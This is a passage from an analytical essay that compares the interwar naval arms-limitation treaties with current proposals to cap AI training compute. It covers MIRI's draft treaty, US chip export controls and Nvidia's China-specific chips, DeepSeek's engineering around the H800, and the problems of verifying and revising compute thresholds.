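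Maurer thinks the treaty was worth having in 1922, but in a passage quoted by Costlow he writes that Britain and the United States "committed a serious strategic blunder" in the 1930s by trying to prolong the limits instead of treating their collapse as a signal to rearm. Their slow start gave Japan a reason to strike early. In a government paper of September 1941, Japanese officials warned that American naval preparations would overtake Japan's "after next autumn". Costlow adds that Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next conference might limit or scrap. Costlow's better-known criticism is that limits push competition elsewhere. The cruisers fit this pattern, though navies spent much less on them than the treaty saved on battleships.

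Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, rejected this kind of criticism. In his memoirs he blamed the lack of warship building on Congress and the president, backed by the public, rather than on the treaty. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also blamed the United States for failing to build what the treaties allowed, and thought the gap with Japan might have been much wider without the treaties. But it found that support for naval reduction had become so firm that rearming was politically difficult even when no agreement was possible. The American government therefore could not credibly threaten Japan with a new naval arms race during the talks of 1935–36.

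The evidence mostly supports Stimson on the United States. The country had 50,000 tons of unused carrier allowance, so it could have built a good deal more without breaking any treaty. Britain has a stronger complaint. The pause left its makers of heavy guns and armour plate with so little work that, by Hall's account, the Vickers-Armstrong combine became the only supplier. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had correctly warned in 1921 that idle yards would make rearmament harder.

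Hall also suggests that the 1935 naval agreement with Germany helped Britain by accident, because it gave the Admiralty a fixed size of German fleet to plan against. Without it, Britain might have overestimated the threat and built battleships with money that the air force needed in 1940. This is speculation, but plausible, because Germany's false declarations hid the weight of its ships more than their number.

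### Ship limits and political agreements

Historians also disagree about whether limits on weapons can work without a wider political settlement. In *Sunken Treaties*, Goldman (1994) distinguishes two approaches to arms control. One combines limits on forces with efforts to settle the underlying disputes, and the other deals only with the weapons. Goldman thinks the first can change relations between powers as well as regulate a military balance.

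At the Washington conference, the powers combined naval limits with political agreements to consult one another in a Pacific crisis and to respect China's territory. The 1936 treaty dealt mostly with the sizes of ships and did not address the quarrel over China.

In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May places *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (Kaufman, 1990) in a more cautious group of works by political scientists. They warn, he says, against agreements that lack lasting public support or that count on public opinion to restrain the other side as well. On this view, the limits can work only if the politics is already favourable. Goldman expects more of the negotiations themselves.

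In 1921 the public in all three main countries wanted relief from naval spending, and Hughes used that skilfully. By 1934 Japanese opinion had turned against the ratio, while British and American voters still favoured limits. The Pacific agreements had helped to get the naval treaty signed, but they did not stop Japan from seizing Manchuria in 1931. The ship limits lasted five years after that breach, so they could outlast the political settlement for a while, but the powers could not renew them without it.

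### The 1968 verdict on compliance

In 1968 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found that the parties had honoured the naval treaties, including the Anglo-German agreement, although its study mentioned the charge at Nuremberg that Germany had built capital ships over the agreed size.

The study was right about most of the obligations but wrong about tonnage. The navies scrapped the ships they had promised to scrap, kept to the pause in battleship building and armed their new cruisers with guns of the permitted calibre. But of the 44 full-sized cruisers begun by the end of 1930, eleven were about 10 per cent or more over the tonnage limit, eight of them Japanese and three Italian.

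The parties mostly kept the rules that a foreign attaché could check by counting ships or looking at their guns. They broke the tonnage limit, which nobody could check without access to the ship. This counts against the study's finding that supervision was not meaningfully related to compliance. The freeze on Pacific bases does not fit this pattern, since Japan seems to have respected it on islands that foreign naval officers could not visit.

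The study's comparison of Germany with the naval powers was also uneven. Inspectors had searched Germany for hidden weapons, but nobody had weighed the Japanese and Italian cruisers, so counting detected violations made compliance with the naval treaty look better than it was.

The study's explanation, that countries keep the agreements they negotiate, is only partly right. It fits Germany, which had the Versailles treaty imposed on it and evaded it in ways that went well beyond a few overweight ships. But Japan and Italy freely negotiated the limits that their cruisers exceeded.

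### What the extra tonnage was worth in battle

Hoffman found no sign that the extra weight of Japan's cruisers affected any battle. He credited Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons, and noted that aircraft decided most of the later fighting.

The battle off Savo Island, near Guadalcanal, supports his view, because surprise and torpedoes mattered far more there than an extra thousand tons. On the night of 9 August 1942, Japanese cruisers sank four Allied heavy cruisers without losing a ship. Only one of the five Japanese heavy cruisers, *Chokai* of the *Takao* class, exceeded the old 10,000-ton limit. Three of the four ships they sank belonged to the *New Orleans* class, the best protected of the early American treaty cruisers.

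Still, exceeding the limit gave Japan something useful. *Myoko* was overweight partly because the naval staff had added torpedo tubes, though Japan could also put torpedoes on destroyers and smaller cruisers.

The heavier European ships gained little from their excess weight when they faced several opponents or an air attack. *Zara* and *Fiume* were helpless against three battleships at Cape Matapan. In May 1941 a torpedo from a carrier aircraft jammed *Bismarck*'s rudder, and *Rodney* and *King George V* then wrecked her with gunfire, although each was several thousand tons lighter. An extra 10 or 20 per cent in tonnage would have mattered more in a duel between two otherwise similar ships, but commanders tried to avoid such even fights.

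The excess was also small beside the fleets as a whole. For Japan's cruisers and two large carriers, including *Kaga* as rebuilt, it comes to roughly:

*Myoko* and *Takao* classes: 4 × 980 + 4 × 1,350 = 9,300 tons

*Mogami* class: 10,000 tons

*Akagi* and *Kaga*: 2,900 + 11,300 = 14,200 tons

Total: 33,500 tons

That is about 4 per cent of the tonnage Japan had in 1930, and at most two-thirds of the carrier tonnage the United States was still entitled to build in 1936.

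## The treaty as a precedent for limits on AI

Several writers on AI policy cited the Washington treaty in 2025 and 2026, some as a warning and others as a model. They debated whether governments could limit the computing power used to train AI models, as the 1922 treaty limited the tonnage of ships. The United States and China have agreed on no such limit. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after their presidents met in Beijing on 14 May 2026, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that a second summit, in Washington that September, ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line.

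### The R Street Institute's warning

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* appeared in the week before the Beijing summit and advised the American government to talk with China but sign nothing. According to the institute, the naval treaty seemed to work for about a decade. Then Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits, after the other navies had spent years designing ships around rules that Japan no longer recognised. The institute concludes that the treaty "merely reorganized the competition" in favour of the country willing to defect.

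Japan's withdrawal released all five countries from the treaty at the same time. Japan gave notice in December 1934, but under Article XXIII the limits bound every signatory, including Japan, until the end of 1936. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, ten months before Japan began *Yamato*. Britain, the United States and France kept to 35,000 tons for a while after the treaty expired, but they had chosen this limit themselves in 1936, without Japan, and they raised it in 1938. The treaty also did more than redirect competition, since the three largest navies abandoned most of the capital ships they had under way or on order in 1921.

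The argument is partly right. Britain and the United States designed *King George V* and *North Carolina* to 35,000 tons while Japan was planning a ship of 64,000 tons. This supports a fair criticism of the 1936 treaty, one close to Maurer's complaint that Britain and the United States tried to prolong the limits for too long.

The institute also overlooks better evidence for its own case. It says a treaty can fail through open withdrawal, as with Japan, or through secret cheating, as when the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban. But there was secret cheating under the naval treaty too. Japan and Italy built eleven cruisers that exceeded the tonnage limit by about 10 per cent or more, and no other government is known to have challenged them while the treaty was in force.

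### The treaty as a drafting model

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, thinks that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on large training runs. The paper cites the 1922 treaty to show that a limit can be lower than what countries already have, since the naval powers had to scrap dozens of ships. It also cites the treaty's inventories of capital ships as a model for a register of AI chips. The 1922 treaty's list of ships by name, which would be the closest drafting model, appears only in a footnote in the paper.

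Scher and colleagues say that a precedent shows a measure is feasible, "not that it will be effective". The caution is justified, because the naval inventories gave a reliable count of ships but not of their tonnage. The register they propose for AI chips would be much stricter. Every 90 days, each country would report the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every large cluster, and foreign inspectors could check the reports.

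The treaty's scrapping of warships is harder to imitate with AI models. A navy that broke up a battleship no longer had it, but anyone can keep a copy of a published AI model. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's limit. The draft therefore lets people keep using these models but restricts how much further they can train them.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, focuses more on how such an agreement would end. He calls the naval treaty a relative success, and partly for that reason would leave out a right of individual withdrawal if no country outside the agreement could build advanced AI. But Article XXIII let any one government end the treaty for everybody, so the treaty is a better precedent for letting one country end an agreement for all than for allowing no exit. Finke also says that Japan gave notice at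 the end of a 24-year period, but it did so less than 13 years after signing.

The naval treaties are a strong counterexample to Mahmood's claim, in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026), that no two unequal states have ever agreed to regulate a critical technology in a way that cost the leader its advantage or held back the other's development. Japan accepted 60 per cent of American capital-ship tonnage and stopped building most of its planned fleet, while the United States gave up eleven unfinished ships that would have widened its lead. Mahmood also makes a milder claim, that a weaker state may accept a poor position because it cannot win the race. This fits Admiral Kato Tomosaburo's reasoning in 1921 well.

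*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects "count-and-cap" limits on AI and argues that the United States should instead deny China chips and chipmaking tools. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument. The paper's interwar evidence is Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. This example is poorly suited to its argument, because the victors imposed those limits on Germany, and the United States would likewise be imposing the recommended policy on China.

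### Counting operations instead of tons

The R Street Institute says that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", because a model's parameter count doesn't track its capability. Parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, are indeed a poor measure. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion of them but uses only 37 billion to process each token (a word or piece of a word).

Most proposals count something else, the arithmetic done during training. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter for every token of training text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

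6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A developer can make this estimate before training starts, and the work needs chips that an inspector can find. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that researchers prefer training compute to parameter counts for this reason, and describes thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. Laws and proposals use very different values:

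| Operations in training | Source | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's draft | The developer needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft | Training is banned |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce it |
| 10²⁶ | California's frontier AI law of 2025 | Developers have safety duties, and the largest must publish a safety plan |

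The two laws work more like the naval treaties' reporting rules than the 35,000-ton limit. A developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties but can still train a model of any size. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, developers had trained about 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by 2025.

A treaty that limits operations must also define an operation, as the naval treaty defined the ton. Chips can save time by using shorter, less precise numbers, so the MIRI draft specifies how to count operations in each number format. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports disagreement over whether to count the computing used to improve a model after its main training, or to run it. The naval delegates faced a similar choice about fuel. They excluded it, which let a navy build a ship with a longer range within the same tonnage. If an AI treaty excludes the computing used to run a model,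 a developer could get better answers within the limit by letting the model work longer on each question.

### Chips designed to fit export rules

The closest modern parallel to the treaty cruisers comes from American export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that reached both of two limits. One was a processing score of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links waste some of their processing power.

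The American chipmaker Nvidia had to get under only one limit to keep selling. It left the processing power of its A100 and H100 chips alone and slowed their links to make versions for China, the A800 and H800:

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Rule it was designed to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | – |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2022 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | – |
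| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 2022 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2023 |

The naval treaty had avoided this mistake, because a cruiser had to stay within both its tonnage limit and its gun limit.

In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test and controlled any chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It added a test of processing power per square millimetre, so that buyers could not get the same result by combining many smaller chips. A lower tier of controls began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, which was 1.3 per cent below that threshold. Because the rule no longer tested link speed, the H20 had the full 900 gigabytes per second.

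After that the rules changed with American policy towards China. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then let sales resume that summer. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider licences case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a processing score below 21,000. That covered Nvidia's H200, which has the same score as the H100. Sellers could send China at most half as much of a product as they sold to American customers, which added a limit on quantity to the limits on each chip. In June 2026, according to Dodge and Hochberg, the department used export controls on AI models, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew two models. By November, according to Mahmood, American policy hawks wanted to close the remaining loopholes in the chip controls to widen the country's lead before negotiating with China.

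Some of those loopholes involve no special chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of tender documents that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services, which rent out computers over the internet. Singapore also charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips.

### How DeepSeek worked around the H800

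DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper published in May 2025, explains that the company avoided tensor parallelism during training because the H800's links inside a server were too slow. Tensor parallelism splits each calculation among several chips, so it needs very fast links between them.

They also changed how data moved between servers. V3 contains 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to eight of them. DeepSeek spread the experts over eight servers with eight chips each. If a token's eight experts were all on different servers, the system would have to send it across the slow network between servers eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The system sent one copy to each server and used the faster links inside to pass it on:

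8 transfers between servers → at most 4

The first change was a direct response to the export limit. The second was probably worth making anyway, because the rule had slowed the links inside each server but not the network between servers. With H100s, the gap between those two speeds would have been even larger. DeepSeek's work resembles the Type 93 torpedo more than the treaty cruisers, because the limit gave engineers a stronger reason to solve a problem that others also had.

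The export case also differs from the naval treaties because China never agreed to the limits. DeepSeek broke no promise by getting more out of a legal chip, and Nvidia was following its own government's rules. The Commerce Department could fix its 2022 mistake within about a year because it needed no other country's consent. But China got nothing in return for the limits, so it had a strong incentive to work around them and develop its own chips. In this way the rules are closer to the Versailles limits on the German navy than to the Washington treaty.

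### How visible the computing is

19FortyFive, a defence website, says that the naval treaty benefited because battleships are "easy to define and hard to hide". The largest data centres are hard to hide too, because they need a great deal of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, and might miss smaller ones. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second, so at full speed a site just large enough to detect would reach MIRI's limit in:

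10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10¹²) = 101,000 seconds, or 28 hours

In practice, training runs at perhaps 40 per cent of full speed, so the run would take about three days. A site a tenth of the size, which satellites might well miss, could finish it in a month. The MIRI draft would therefore require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility, and it relies on sales records, power data, informants and inspections as well as satellites.

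Finding the chips that already exist would be the hardest part. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, located the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it linked 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably do much better. New chips are easier to track because a handful of companies make nearly all of them.

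Seeing a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are doing. They could be training a forbidden model or running a permitted one, just as a cruiser low in the water could be carrying illegal armour or a full load of oil. Proposed ways to tell the difference include cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeating part of a declared training run to check the result. Scher and colleagues think chips that report reliably on their own use could take another two to five years to develop, and propose giving inspectors physical access until then.

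Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose valuable secrets, and that attempts to protect the secrets leave more doubt about compliance. Japan raised a similar objection in 1938, saying that a country with a smaller navy could not safely disclose its plans. Daley considers an agreement to give warning of large training runs, without limiting them, weaker but still useful. The naval powers' 1936 treaty also required advance notice, though it kept limits on ship size as well.

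*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more hopeful. It finds that the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, while weaker earlier systems had significant ones. The naval treaties had no inspections, so their verification was weaker than any of these systems. Their overweight cruisers are therefore good evidence of what happens without inspection but reveal little about how an inspected AI agreement would work.

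### How fast each unit gains in power

Warships of a given tonnage improved slowly. *Nelson*, completed in 1927, and *North Carolina*, which entered service in 1941, both had nine 16-inch guns on a nominal 35,000 tons. *North Carolina* was 5 knots faster and better in many other ways, but a naval officer of 1927 would have recognised her as the same kind of ship.

An operation of AI training becomes more useful much faster, because researchers keep finding better methods and data. Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for the five years that Finke proposes for a first agreement:

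60 ÷ 8 = 7.5 halvings

2^7.5 = about 180

Under the same limit, a developer could then use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that would have needed 1.8 × 10²⁶ at the start, which is above California's threshold. Progress might slow, particularly if developers could no longer test new methods at large scale, but even much slower progress would outpace improvements in warship design.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports limits on computing power by citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train models and their scores on standard tests. The correlation is good evidence that computing power is a useful proxy for capability when comparing models, but it does not show that a fixed amount will keep producing the same capability as methods improve.

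The MIRI draft tries to slow this growth by banning or controlling research that would make training much more efficient. The naval treaties had no such restrictions and left designers free to develop welding, better engines and stronger hulls. Compliance with a research ban would be harder to check than the number of chips, because a useful idea can fit in a short document. For this, the draft would rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

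### Changing the limit

A limit that loses its meaning this quickly needs regular revision. Amending the 1922 treaty required unanimous consent, and in 1938 the powers took three months to agree on a new battleship limit after giving notice that they would exceed the old one. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold without a new law. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would expire after thirty days unless an executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it, and either country could veto it. MIRI also proposes a full review every three years.

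The naval limit on battleships went up, and raising a limit is easier to agree on because nobody has to give up anything. To hold AI capability steady while methods improved, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, banning training runs that had been legal the year before. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that monitoring known sites and tracking new chips could still work at lower thresholds, but that searches for hidden sites would eventually fail because the sites would look like ordinary buildings.

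Finke proposes an agreement that would start with a strict limit and raise it in steps as safety research progressed, under conditions that a new organisation would spend the first five years writing. A country could leave with four months' notice, a period he chose because the fastest large data centre so far took about that long to build. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, and *King George V* took nearly four years to build, so a navy that planned to leave could not have finished a new battleship before its rivals were free to start their own. Four months would give much less protection, since a country could prepare its software, data and power supply before giving notice. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the other members could act to make sure that the departing country could not build superintelligence.

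Finke thinks it may be possible to limit what an AI system can do, such as copying itself or carrying out serious cyberattacks, rather than the computing used to train it. But nobody has yet defined levels of ability in a way that developers could not game, so he favours a limit that is easier to verify, with conditions for raising it. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities, but they chose to limit computing operations because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Naval architects could estimate a battleship's speed, armour and firepower from its plans, years before it was finished, but AI developers have to train a model before they can test it, and by then a dangerous system may already exist.
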